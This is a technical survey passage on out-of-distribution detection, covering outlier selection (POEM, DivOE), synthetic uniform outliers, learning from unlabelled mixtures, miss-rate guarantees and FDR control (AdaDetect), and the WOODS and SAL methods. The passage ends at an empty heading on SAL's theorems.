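If training always uses the outliers that are hardest for the current network, it may keep selecting the same kind. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) adds some randomness to the selection, guided by how uncertain the detector is. It defines an outlier's boundary score as $-|f(x)|$, where $f(x)$ is the true log-odds that $x$ is an outlier. The score is highest, at zero, where an input is equally likely to be ID or an outlier.

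Since nobody knows $f$, POEM estimates it as $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features from the network's last hidden layer. Bayesian linear regression gives a whole distribution of plausible weights:

$$w\sim\mathcal N\big(\tau^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\;A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=\tau^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top+\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of recent training examples, $y$ holds their target values, $\tau^2$ is the assumed noise variance and $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance of the weights. The variance of $w$ stays large in directions of feature space that the training examples barely cover. Before each pass through the training data, POEM draws one $w$ from this distribution, scores 400,000 surrogates with it, trains on the 50,000 with the smallest $|w^\top\phi(x)|$ and then updates the distribution.

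Suppose the estimated log-odds are close to 1 for cartoons, with almost no uncertainty, and 3 for satellite photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. A greedy method always picks cartoons. Under posterior sampling, satellite photographs fall closer to the boundary than cartoons in about 14% of draws, so the network occasionally trains on them, which gives more information about their log-odds.

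POEM chooses outliers by Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems in which a learner tries options and observes rewards. An outlier's true log-odds are hard to measure, so POEM gives every outlier a target of 3 and every ID input a target of −3, whatever their distance from the boundary. The usual guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the reward depends on the choice, but POEM's target is the same whichever outlier it chooses.

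### Do boundary outliers reduce the error?

*POEM* proves its theorem for ID data and outliers drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ respectively. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $\theta^\top x>0$, where $\theta$ is half the difference between the average ID input and the average training outlier. Its false-alarm and miss rates both equal the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\mu^\top\theta/\|\theta\|$, so both fall as this ratio grows.

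Write $m=\|\mu\|$ and suppose there are $n$ examples of each kind. If the chosen outliers have an average $|f(x)|$ of at most $\varepsilon$, then with high probability

$$\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\|\theta\|}\;\ge\;\frac{m^2-m^{3/2}-\varepsilon/2}{2\sqrt{(d+1)/n+m^2}}.$$

The bound rises as $\varepsilon$ falls, which Ming and colleagues take to show the benefit of choosing outliers near the boundary. Yet the same proof steps give a higher bound for outliers drawn at random:

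$$\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\|\theta\|}\;\ge\;\frac{m^2-m^{3/2}}{\sqrt{(d+1)/n+m^2}}.$$

This is more than twice as large, so the theorem does not show that selection beats random choice. In this model, selection makes the detector worse. Typical outliers average about $-\mu$, so subtracting them reinforces the signal from the ID data. Boundary outliers average about zero along $\mu$, so they add no signal, but they add just as much noise in the other directions. With $m=3$, $d=100$ and 20 examples of each kind, the error rate is about 0.4% with random outliers and 1.9% with boundary outliers. The term with $\varepsilon$ only limits how far onto the ID side the chosen outliers could lie.

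This result comes from the averaging rule, which POEM itself does not use. A network that adjusts its boundary to fit individual examples may well learn more from hard ones. The model also assumes that test outliers have the same distribution as the surrogates, so it cannot show whether hard surrogates help detect other kinds of outlier.

Experiments disagree about how much selection helps. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, repeated the comparison by fine-tuning trained classifiers for ten epochs with Tiny ImageNet as surrogates. Ming and colleagues had trained for 100 epochs with downsampled ImageNet. The mean FPR95, in percent, was:

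| Selection | Ming: CIFAR-10 | Ming: CIFAR-100 | Zhu: CIFAR-10 | Zhu: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 27.9 |
| Greedy (ATOM without adversarial training) | 4.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 27.6 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.5 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 26.5 |

Posterior sampling clearly helped in the first setting but hardly helped in the second. The greedy method in the first setting also used a different training loss, but when both methods used the same loss, posterior sampling still did better, at 2.8% and 17.1%.

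Performance differs greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. A published POEM network for CIFAR-100 missed half of the cropped photographs from the LSUN scene collection but none of the shrunken ones. Its surrogate outliers were also shrunken photographs, so it may have learned to recognise shrinking, like the discriminator that learned to detect resizing.

### Moving outliers towards the boundary

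If the pool contains no hard outliers, one can try to make some. DivOE, by Zhu and colleagues, takes half of the surrogates in each batch and changes their pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the OE loss. Like DAL's search for worst-case outliers, this pushes the surrogates towards inputs on which the network is wrongly confident.

Their theorem uses the bound from *POEM* but replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\alpha-\tau(\epsilon)$, where $\tau(\epsilon)$ generally grows with $\epsilon$, the permitted size of the change. They assume that larger changes bring outliers closer to the true boundary, and do not derive this from how the method works. The theorem also has the same problem as the one in *POEM*, which is that random outliers have a better bound.

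The evidence that altered outliers lie closer to the true boundary comes from the network's own features and energy scores. These show that the altered outliers look more in-distribution to the network, but they may be no closer to the true boundary. Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained with outlier exposure missed 3.7% of ordinary outliers but 99.9% after small adversarial changes. An image of a mailbox still shows a mailbox after its pixels are slightly altered, so it remains an outlier even when the detector accepts it.

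Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation needs original outliers that are not far from the ID data. On CIFAR-100, altering half of the outliers with DivOE lowered the mean FPR95 from plain OE's 27.7% to 24.8%, but altering all of them raised it to 43.2%. Adding random noise to half of them instead gave 26.2%, about half of DivOE's improvement, so not all of the gain comes from moving outliers towards the boundary.

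### What the Gaussian geometry builds in

In the ball model, a detector that rejects outliers just outside the ID data also rejects every outlier further away, so concentrating on near outliers doesn't weaken detection of far ones. A half-space gives less protection, because it accepts everything beyond the ID data on the side away from the outliers. For example, in the model from *POEM*, the detector accepts an input at $10\mu$ even though it is extremely unlikely to be ID.

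A neural network gives no such guarantee and could flag only a ring of near outliers around the ID data. Selection partly corrects for this, but only in regions where the pool has surrogates. If the network starts accepting distant surrogates, they become "hard" and the next round selects them.

### The patient with low blood pressure

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, start from the opposite problem, that real outliers leave large regions empty. Their example is a detector that is trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure, and is then applied to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

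To put numbers on it, suppose healthy readings have mean 120 and known outliers have mean 160, both with standard deviation 10. Suppose also that the learner replaces half of the known outliers with synthetic ones, spread uniformly between 40 and 240. The likelihood ratio is then:

| Reading | Known outliers only | Half known, half uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.0000000000007 | 17,000 |
| 120 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
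| 160 | 3,000 | 1,700 |

With known outliers only, the ideal detector scores a reading of 70 as even more likely to be healthy than one of 120, because 70 is far rarer than 120 among patients with high blood pressure. Adding uniform outliers reverses this ranking, as in the earlier example with an input at −6, but hardly changes the score for a reading of 160.

In general, if a share $\kappa$ of the training outliers are known ones and the inputs lie in a unit cube, the outlier density becomes

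$$p_{\text{out}}(x)=\kappa\,p_{\text{known}}(x)+(1-\kappa)\;\ge\;1-\kappa.$$

Because this density never falls to zero, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the ID density shrinks. When $\kappa=0$, the detector ranks inputs by ID density, as a detector trained against uniform noise does. Lau and colleagues thus connect detection without real outliers to detection with a few labelled ones.

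### A jump in the target function

Their second argument for synthetic outliers concerns how easily a network can learn. If ID inputs are labelled 1 and outliers −1, the average label at $x$, called the regression function, is $2P(\text{ID}\mid x)-1$. When ID data and known outliers occupy neighbouring regions that do not overlap, this function jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, even if both densities fall smoothly to zero there. Any continuous function, including an ordinary network, then differs from it by at least 1 near the border.

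One of their examples puts known outliers between 0 and 0.5 and ID data between 0.5 and 1, each with a triangular density. Without synthetic outliers, the regression function jumps at 0.5. If half of the training inputs are ID and half of the outliers are uniform, it instead becomes, between 0.5 and 0.75,

$$\frac{16(x-0.5)-0.5}{16(x-0.5)+0.5}.$$

This starts at −1, crosses zero at about 0.53 and reaches 0.78 at the ID peak. The jump is gone, but the best classifier now flags the ID inputs at both edges of their range, about 1.6% of the total.

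The jump is more of a problem for the proof than for the learner. A network can classify well without matching the regression function, because it only has to get the sign right. In the example, the continuous function $x-0.5$ separates ID data from known outliers perfectly, and perfectly separable data are usually the easy case. The patient with low blood pressure is the stronger reason for adding synthetic outliers.

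### How quickly the network learns

With a continuous regression function, Lau and colleagues can bound the excess risk, which is how much more often the trained network misclassifies inputs from the training mixture than the best possible classifier does. Let $n$ be the size of the smallest of the three samples (ID data, known outliers and synthetic outliers). With high probability, the excess risk is at most a constant times

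$$\left(\frac{(\log n)^4}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d+\alpha(q+2)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how smooth the regression function is, and $q$ is larger when fewer inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions.

The dimension $d$ in the exponent makes the rate very slow. With $\alpha=q=1$ and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes $2^{(d+3)/2}$ times as much data. That is a factor of 8 in three dimensions and about $10^{58}$ in the 384 dimensions of one of their experiments. The guarantee also applies only to the training mixture, so it covers an unknown kind of outlier only to the extent that uniform points can represent it.

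Lau and colleagues recommend using as many synthetic outliers as there are real training examples of both kinds combined. The theorem does not require this particular number, since matching the number of known outliers is enough to obtain the rate when they are the smallest sample. The recommendation is better understood as a compromise, because too many synthetic outliers can leave the known ones with little influence.

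An experiment on network traffic shows this trade-off. Its scores are areas under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), for which higher is better and a random score gets roughly the share of outliers in the test data:

| Synthetic outliers per real example | Denial of service (unknown) | Probing (unknown) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
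| 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

One synthetic outlier per thousand real examples already brought most of the benefit for unknown attacks. Detection of the known attack got steadily worse.

### Five benchmarks

The full experiments covered network attacks, thyroid disease, heart arrhythmia, defects in manufactured objects and harmful text. In each, the training data included one or more known kinds of outlier, and most test outliers were of other kinds. Adding synthetic outliers to a plain classifier improved AUPR for 19 of 24 unknown kinds. On the thyroid data, AUPR rose from 0.57 to 0.82 for an unknown condition and from 0.51 to 0.75 for a known one, though the results without synthetic outliers varied greatly between runs. On the arrhythmia data, AUPR stayed at about 0.85.

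For known kinds, Lau and colleagues report improvements in five of seven cases, but one of those five is privilege escalation, whose score fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

The benefit also depended on the type of detector. Synthetic outliers improved detection of 16 and 19 of the 24 unknown kinds for two other methods that resemble plain classification. They improved detection of only nine for DeepSAD, which first trains a network to reconstruct its inputs.

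### Uniform points in high dimensions

Uniform points are sparse in high dimensions, and they also do not fall where they would be most useful. In a unit cube with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all of them lie between 8.7 and 9.8 units from the centre. If the ID data lie within 3 units of the centre, a detector that accepts a ball of any radius from 3 to 8.7 makes no training errors. Training on these synthetic outliers therefore does not determine whether the detector accepts a test outlier 5 units from the centre.

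One response is to sample outliers in a learned feature space. For photographs and text, Lau and colleagues converted each input into features from a pretrained network (1,024 numbers per image and 384 per text), then generated synthetic outliers in that feature space. These features depend more on an image's content than on its individual pixels, so a simple boundary between ID features and uniform points has a better chance of also excluding real outliers.

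The gains were most consistent on the photographs of manufactured objects, which had the most dimensions and the fewest training examples. This is evidence that uniform points can help in high dimensions. It does not show that the feature space was responsible for the gains, because there was no comparison with uniform points in raw pixel space. Using a learned space also fails if the pretrained network gives a defective object almost the same features as a sound one, because no choice of synthetic outliers will then separate them.

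The network-traffic experiment suggests another possible explanation. Most of the gain came from using a thousandth of the recommended number of points, which is too few to fill much space. Combined with the network's own tendency to form simple boundaries, a few distant points may be enough to stop it from extending its "ID" region indefinitely.

### Near outliers or empty regions

In the blood-pressure example, the choice between the two approaches is the earlier trade-off between one-sided and two-sided detectors. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector trained only on high readings misses fewer high outliers than one trained only on uniform outliers, but it misses almost all the low ones.

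Hard surrogates suit near-OOD inputs similar to those in the pool, such as pickup trucks when the pool includes other vehicles. Uniform outliers help detect inputs unlike anything in training, but do little to separate a pickup truck from a truck. A developer can use both, and the experiments with DivOE and network traffic suggest that a small share of artificial outliers may be enough.

Even together, pool selection and uniform sampling leave a gap close to the ID data, in directions where there are no surrogate outliers. For the skin-lesion model, a rare condition that resembles a familiar one and appears in no image collection could fall in this gap. Selection cannot find it because it isn't in the pool, and uniformly sampled points almost never land near it.

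## What an unlabelled mixture reveals

A deployed skin-lesion model will eventually receive photographs of a rare condition that appears in no image collection. These photographs arrive unlabelled, mixed with many ordinary ID ones. Someone with enough of this wild data and a clean ID sample can still learn to rank inputs as well as someone who has labelled outliers.

### The ranking identity

To see why, divide the density of the wild data by the ID density:

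$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi L(x).$$

For any $\pi$ above zero, this ratio rises with the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, so both rank inputs in the same order. The four kinds of input in the earlier table had likelihood ratios of 0.06, 12, 8 and 3. With $\pi=0.1$, the new ratios are 0.91, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.2, which are much closer together.

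Scott and Blanchard's *Novelty detection* (2009) therefore proposes labelling every wild input an outlier and training a classifier to tell ID data from wild data. Most of those labels are wrong, but the errors don't change the ideal ranking. The learner does not need to know $\pi$, or to pick out the outliers first as some methods for neural networks do.

The training loss does matter. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the cross-entropy loss gives a score that ranks examples correctly. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, gives only a yes-or-no answer at one fixed threshold.

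The mixture can reveal outliers that sit in the middle of the ID data. Suppose ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution and outliers cluster around 0 with standard deviation 0.1. A detector that flags low ID density accepts all of these outliers. But if $\pi=0.1$, about 24% of wild inputs lie within 0.2 of zero, compared with 16% of ID inputs. A thousand outliers there produce a visible excess, even though each one looks normal on its own. The best detector with 5% false alarms flags everything within 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of the outliers.

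### From acceptance rates to miss rates

Let $A_{\text{wild}}(h)$ be the share of wild inputs that a detector $h$ accepts. This includes both ID inputs and missed outliers:

$$A_{\text{wild}}(h)=(1-\pi)\big(1-F(h)\big)+\pi M(h).$$

Among detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs also misses the fewest outliers. The task therefore reduces to Neyman–Pearson classification, with wild data in place of labelled outliers. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove that the reduction also holds for restricted classes of detectors, provided that some detector in the class has a false-alarm rate of exactly the limit $\alpha$ and the lowest miss rate possible under that limit.

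If $M^*$ and $A^*_{\text{wild}}$ are the best detector's miss rate and acceptance rate, then rearranging gives

$$M(h)-M^*=\frac{A_{\text{wild}}(h)-A^*_{\text{wild}}+(1-\pi)\big(F(h)-\alpha\big)}{\pi}.$$

Without labels, the miss rate has to be inferred from the acceptance rate on wild inputs, and the division by $\pi$ magnifies any error. With $\pi=0.1$ and 5% false alarms, a detector that misses 20% of outliers accepts 87.5% of wild inputs, and one that misses 30% accepts 88.5%. An error of 0.01 in the acceptance rate therefore becomes an error of 0.1 in the miss rate. If the detector also exceeds the false-alarm limit by 0.01, the miss rate can be underestimated by another 0.09.

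Now suppose the learner has $m$ ID inputs and $n$ wild inputs. It picks the detector that accepts the fewest wild inputs in the sample, among those that roughly meet the false-alarm limit. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and some constant $c$, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(\hat h)\le\alpha+c\,e_m,\qquad M(\hat h)\le M^*+\frac{c}{\pi}(e_m+e_n),\qquad e_k=\sqrt{\frac{d\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{k}}.$$

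(The paper prints $n$ instead of $m$ in the first bound, which must be a slip, since only the ID sample constrains the false-alarm rate.)

Apart from the logarithm, the errors shrink at the same rate as with labelled outliers, and the theorem holds for any outlier distribution. The earlier impossibility results showed that ID data alone cannot achieve this. In ordinary two-class problems, by contrast, unlabelled data usually improve such guarantees only slightly.

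But the factor $1/\pi$ makes the required samples much larger. Ignoring logarithms, matching the guarantee from 10,000 labelled outliers takes about a million wild inputs when $\pi=0.1$, of which 100,000 are outliers. The ID sample must also grow. Scott and Blanchard write that the difficulty of small $\pi$ "cannot be avoided", though it is milder where ID data are rare. Outside the ID support, every wild input is an outlier, and the learner needs only about $1/\pi$ times as many wild inputs as labelled outliers.

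### When outliers are scarce

Blanchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 18 standard datasets, using simple density estimates for both. One detector flagged low ID density, and the other flagged a high ratio of wild density to ID density. Three of the datasets show the range of AUROCs:

| Dataset (features) | ID density only | Wild data, $\pi=0.5$ | $\pi=0.2$ | $\pi=0.1$ | $\pi=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
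| Banana (2) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Waveform (21) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Splice (60) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Wild data helped most on datasets with at least 18 features. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the uniform outliers implied by the density approach become less realistic as the number of features grows. Over all 18 datasets, the wild-data detector was clearly better than the density detector at $\pi=0.5$. It ranked behind the density detector on average at $\pi=0.1$, though the difference was not statistically significant. At $\pi=0.1$, the wild samples for the smallest datasets contained fewer than ten outliers.

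With $\pi=0$, the classifier is trained to separate two samples from the same distribution, so it can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues propose mixing some uniform noise into the wild data. If there are no real outliers, the noise makes the detector rely on ID density, and if there are many, they outweigh the noise. On the banana data with $\pi=0$, adding as many noise points as there were wild inputs raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92. In theory, the share of noise should shrink as the sample grows, but the two cases conflict over the rate, because it must shrink slowly to help when $\pi=0$ and quickly to do no harm when $\pi>0$.

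### Why the data do not determine the share of outliers

A learner can rank inputs without knowing $\pi$ and set a false-alarm limit from ID data alone. But it needs $\pi$ to calculate the miss rate from the acceptance rates, and even unlimited ID and wild data may not determine $\pi$.

Imagine a factory with photographs of products that it knows to be sound, and a wild stream that includes some defective ones. Each photograph shows no mark, a scratch or a crack:

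| Photograph | Sound products | Wild stream | Defective products if $\pi=0.1$ | Defective products if $\pi=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 80% | 72% | 0% | 40% |
| Scratch | 20% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Crack | 0% | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Two explanations fit the wild stream exactly. In the first, a tenth of the products are defective and all of those have cracks. In the second, a fifth are defective, but only half of those have cracks and the rest look just like sound products. A detector that flags cracks misses no defective products in the first case and half of them in the second.

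To rule out such ambiguity, the outlier distribution must be irreducible, meaning that it contains no share of the ID distribution. Formally, nobody can write it as

$$P_{\text{out}}=\gamma P_{\text{in}}+(1-\gamma)Q$$

with $\gamma>0$ and some other distribution $Q$. When both distributions have densities, this means that $L$ gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the ID data. By the ranking identity, the lowest value of $p_{\text{wild}}/p_{\text{in}}$ is then $1-\pi$. In the factory, the lowest value is 0.9, which gives $\pi=0.1$. If the true value is 0.2, this calculation is wrong because half of the defective products follow the same distribution as sound ones.

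Irreducibility does not require the distributions to have separate supports. If ID inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then normal outliers with mean 3 and the same standard deviation are irreducible, because $L$ approaches 0 far to the left. Normal outliers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 are not irreducible, because $L$ never drops below 0.5. If these outliers make up 20% of wild data, the calculation estimates their share as 10%. Irreducibility is often plausible for photographs, since it needs only some kind of ID image that outliers almost never resemble.

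Whether or not it holds, the calculation gives the smallest $\pi$ that fits the data. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for finite samples. Any detector that accepts some ID inputs satisfies

$$\pi\ge1-\frac{A_{\text{wild}}(h)}{1-F(h)},$$

and they allow for sampling error before taking the best bound over a class of detectors. If the result is above zero, the wild data almost certainly contain outliers.

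They also prove that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions, except when the number of possible inputs is finite. Suppose outliers follow the ID distribution, except that they never fall in a region that holds a millionth of ID data. This outlier distribution is irreducible, yet a thousand wild inputs would look the same whether none or all of them were outliers. For any estimator of $\pi$ and any fixed sample size, some pair of distributions makes the average error at least 1/6.

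### Guaranteeing a miss rate

In some applications, the user wants to limit misses instead of false alarms. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Scientists might want it to flag 95% of insects from species absent from its training data, and they may know roughly how common such insects are.

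The method starts with any detector that gives scores and chooses its threshold $t$. Let $\hat A_{\text{in}}(t)$ and $\hat A_{\text{wild}}(t)$ be the shares of ID and wild samples that score at least $t$. If $\pi$ is known, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat M(t)=\frac{\hat A_{\text{wild}}(t)-(1-\pi)\hat A_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}.$$

The method picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most a target $q$, because lower thresholds cause fewer false alarms. With $n$ ID inputs and $n$ wild inputs, the true miss rate is at most $q+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

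$$n>\frac12\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2.$$

The last factor comes from the formula for $\hat M$, in which an error of $u$ in each acceptance rate can add up to an error of $u(2-\pi)/\pi$ in the miss rate. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, the theorem's sample size is about 7,900 inputs of each type when $\pi=0.5$, 315,000 when $\pi=0.1$ and 35 million when $\pi=0.01$.

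Labels would be far more efficient. About 740 labelled outliers are enough to estimate the miss rate to within 0.05 at every threshold, with the same confidence. When $\pi=0.1$, checking about 7,400 wild inputs by hand would yield that many.

In simulations, the method needed much less data than the theorem requires. With a target detection rate of 98%, $\pi=0.1$ and 10,000 inputs of each type, it caught 97.5% of outliers on average. The theorem requires about 860,000 of each to guarantee the detection rate that 95% of the runs reached. But with $\pi=0.01$ and 100 of each, the method caught only 71%.

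The theorem assumes that scores have continuous distributions and that later outliers follow the same distribution as those in the wild data. It holds even for a bad detector, but a bad detector raises many false alarms. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, aimed for a 5% miss rate on six datasets and got false-alarm rates from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and $\pi$. Users can estimate the false-alarm rate from the ID sample before deploying the detector.

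The user does not need the exact value of $\pi$. An upper bound is enough if, at every threshold, the detector accepts at least as large a share of ID inputs as of wild inputs. But a loose bound is expensive. Suppose $\pi=0.1$ and some threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 5% of outliers, and so 86% of wild inputs. The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the value that the user enters for $\pi$:

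| Value entered for $\pi$ | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | −5% |
| 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.11 | 13% |

With an estimate of 0.11 for $\pi$, the method would reject this good threshold and choose a stricter one. In the 2022 experiments, overestimating $\pi$ by at most 0.01 raised the false-alarm rate by up to 25 percentage points. With an estimate of 0.09, the method would accept the threshold and probably even a looser one, which would break the guarantee.

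So the guarantee requires an upper bound on $\pi$, but the data can provide only a lower bound. In 2018, Liu and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to estimate a tight upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that any such method must make further assumptions about the distributions. The nine estimators tested in the 2022 paper are designed to estimate the smallest $\pi$ that fits the data. In the factory, that would be 0.1 even if the true value were 0.2, and the user would conclude that a detector which misses half of the defective products misses none. A trustworthy upper bound has to come from other information, such as scientific knowledge or a hand-checked sample.

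### Limiting false discoveries

A team that checks every alarm may care most about what share of them are false. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains 100 outliers. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 495 ID inputs, so even if it catches every outlier, 83% of its alarms are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID.

Marandon and colleagues control the FDR with a method called AdaDetect. In their experiments, it worked as follows:

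1. Divide 5,000 ID inputs into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for a reserve.
2. Mix the reserve with the 1,000 unlabelled inputs in the test batch.
3. Train a classifier to tell the 4,000 ID inputs from this mixture, and use it to score the mixture.
4. Choose the loosest threshold at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10%.

The reserve provides the estimate in the last step. If a threshold flags 80 inputs from the batch and 5 from the reserve, the estimate is about (5+1)/80, or 7.5%, which is acceptable. If a looser threshold flags 100 from the batch and 11 from the reserve, the estimate is 12%, which is too high.

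The second step prevents overfitting from biasing the estimate. A flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs. If it trained on the batch without the reserve, it might score ID inputs in the batch as more suspicious than ID inputs in the reserve, and the estimate would be too low. When the two are mixed, the classifier cannot treat their ID inputs differently. Adding the reserve also dilutes the outliers, here from 10% of the batch to 5% of the mixture, but by the ranking identity this does not change the ideal ranking.

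The FDR is guaranteed to be at most the target times the share of ID inputs in the batch, here 10% × 0.9 = 9%. This guarantee holds for any sample size and any classifier, however bad, and does not require a value for $\pi$. The main assumption is that the ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution given the outliers. Independent draws from one ID distribution satisfy this. The proof also assumes that no two inputs have the same score.

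AdaDetect does not guarantee that it will find any outliers. With handwritten fours as ID data and nines as outliers, a convolutional network trained with the mixture found 93% of the nines with an FDR of 9%. A similar network trained only on fours found 3%, so most of the gain came from the mixture. But a simpler network trained with the mixture found only 1% of the nines while also keeping its FDR within the limit. Marandon and colleagues do prove a bound on how many outliers the method misses, but its error term again involves dividing by the share of outliers in the mixture.

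Very rare outliers are especially hard to detect. With 1,000 inputs each in the batch and the reserve, AdaDetect must flag at least ten inputs or none, because the estimate for nine is 1/9, or 11%, even if nothing in the reserve is flagged. A lone outlier would therefore go undetected unless the reserve were about ten times as large. The result also depends on how the ID data happen to be divided, a problem that *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) addresses.

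### Wild data and later data

The ranking identity assumes that ID inputs in the wild data follow the same distribution as the clean ID sample. Suppose 10% of the clean ID photographs were taken at night, compared with 30% of those in the wild data. With $\pi=0.1$, an ID night photograph has a density ratio of about 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while a daytime outlier with a true likelihood ratio of 12 has a density ratio of only about 1.9. The classifier would flag the ID night photographs before such outliers. Some of these photographs would be counted as outliers in the lower bound on $\pi$, and AdaDetect's guarantee would no longer apply.

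AdaDetect trains on the same batch in which it has to find outliers, so it needs no assumption about later ones, but a detector that stays in use after training does. The total share of outliers can change without affecting the ranking or the miss rate, but later outliers must resemble those in the mixture. For the ranking, the likelihood ratios of the later outliers only need to put inputs in the same order as those of the mixture's outliers. If the mixture's outliers lie around 3 and later ones around −3, the detector fails just as it would with badly chosen surrogates.

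A guaranteed miss rate is more fragile, because it can fail when the proportions of existing kinds of outlier change, even if no new kind appears. Suppose 90% of the wild outliers are house numbers, of which the detector misses 1%, and 10% are pickup trucks, of which it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 5%. If pickup trucks later make up half of the outliers, it rises to 21%. Liu and colleagues accept the assumption of a fixed outlier distribution for their insect surveys but not for adversarial settings, where someone can choose inputs that the detector misses.

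## Filtering outliers from unlabelled data

Given enough data, a classifier trained to tell ID data from wild data learns the right ranking, even though most of its "outlier" labels are wrong. Those wrong labels are a bigger problem when the sample is limited, especially if outliers are rare. Several methods for neural networks therefore select the wild inputs most likely to be outliers and use only those as outliers in training. Others keep the whole mixture and use constraints to limit the effect of the wrong labels.

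### Training on the whole mixture

WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, extends Blanchard and colleagues' approach to a network that must also classify ID data. For a network with weights $\theta$, let $A_{\text{wild}}(\theta)$ be the share of wild inputs it accepts, $F(\theta)$ its false-alarm rate and $C(\theta)$ the share of ID inputs it puts in the wrong class. The problem is

$$\min_\theta A_{\text{wild}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\theta)\le\alpha,\quad C(\theta)\le c_{\max}.$$

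Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors, so WOODS replaces $C$ with the cross-entropy loss and the yes-or-no decision with a soft acceptance between 0 and 1,

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{wE(x)}},$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy and training also sets the slope $w$. With $w=1$, an energy of −3 gives an acceptance of 0.95 and an energy of 3 gives 0.05. Since $a(x)$ and $1-a(x)$ add up to 1, the earlier formula linking acceptance rates to miss rates still holds for the soft versions. This lets Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound like Blanchard and colleagues', with the same factor $1/\pi$.

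A variant with a separate detector output and a hinge loss did better in the main experiments. The proof does not cover this variant, because the hinge penalties for accepting and flagging an input do not add up to a constant.

WOODS enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each broken limit and increases its weight if the violation persists. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set $\alpha=0.05$ and chose some other settings using validation outliers from the same source as the wild ones. A team with only unlabelled data would not have these validation outliers.

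### How SAL selects candidates

Du and colleagues call their method SAL, for "separate and learn". It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. For each labelled ID input, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. Average these to get the reference gradient $\bar g$.
3. For each wild input, treat the classifier's predicted label as correct and compute the gradient $g_i$. The differences $g_i-\bar g$ form the columns of a matrix.
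4. Find the matrix's top singular vector $v$, the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i\langle g_i-\bar g,u\rangle^2$.
5. Give each wild input the filtering score $\tau_i=\langle g_i-\bar g,v\rangle^2$.
6. Select the inputs with $\tau_i>T$ as candidate outliers. The threshold $T$ can be one that, say, 95% of ID inputs fall below.
7. Train a detector to tell the labelled ID data from the candidates, while also training the network to classify ID data.

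For example, suppose there are only two weights. Three wild ID inputs have differences of (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0), and two outliers have (3, 1) and (2, 1). The top singular vector is then about (0.93, 0.36), which points towards the outliers. Their scores are about 10 and 5, while the ID inputs score below 0.01.

The filter relies on outliers having long gradients, but some have short ones. For the final layer of a network with the cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length is the length of the input's feature vector times a factor that grows with the classifier's uncertainty. This factor is 0.71 for an ID image split evenly between "cat" and "dog". It is about 0.01 for an outlier, such as a house number, that the classifier labels a truck with 99% probability. If their feature vectors are equally long, the filter is likely to select the ambiguous ID image and miss the house number.

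### SAL's three theorems

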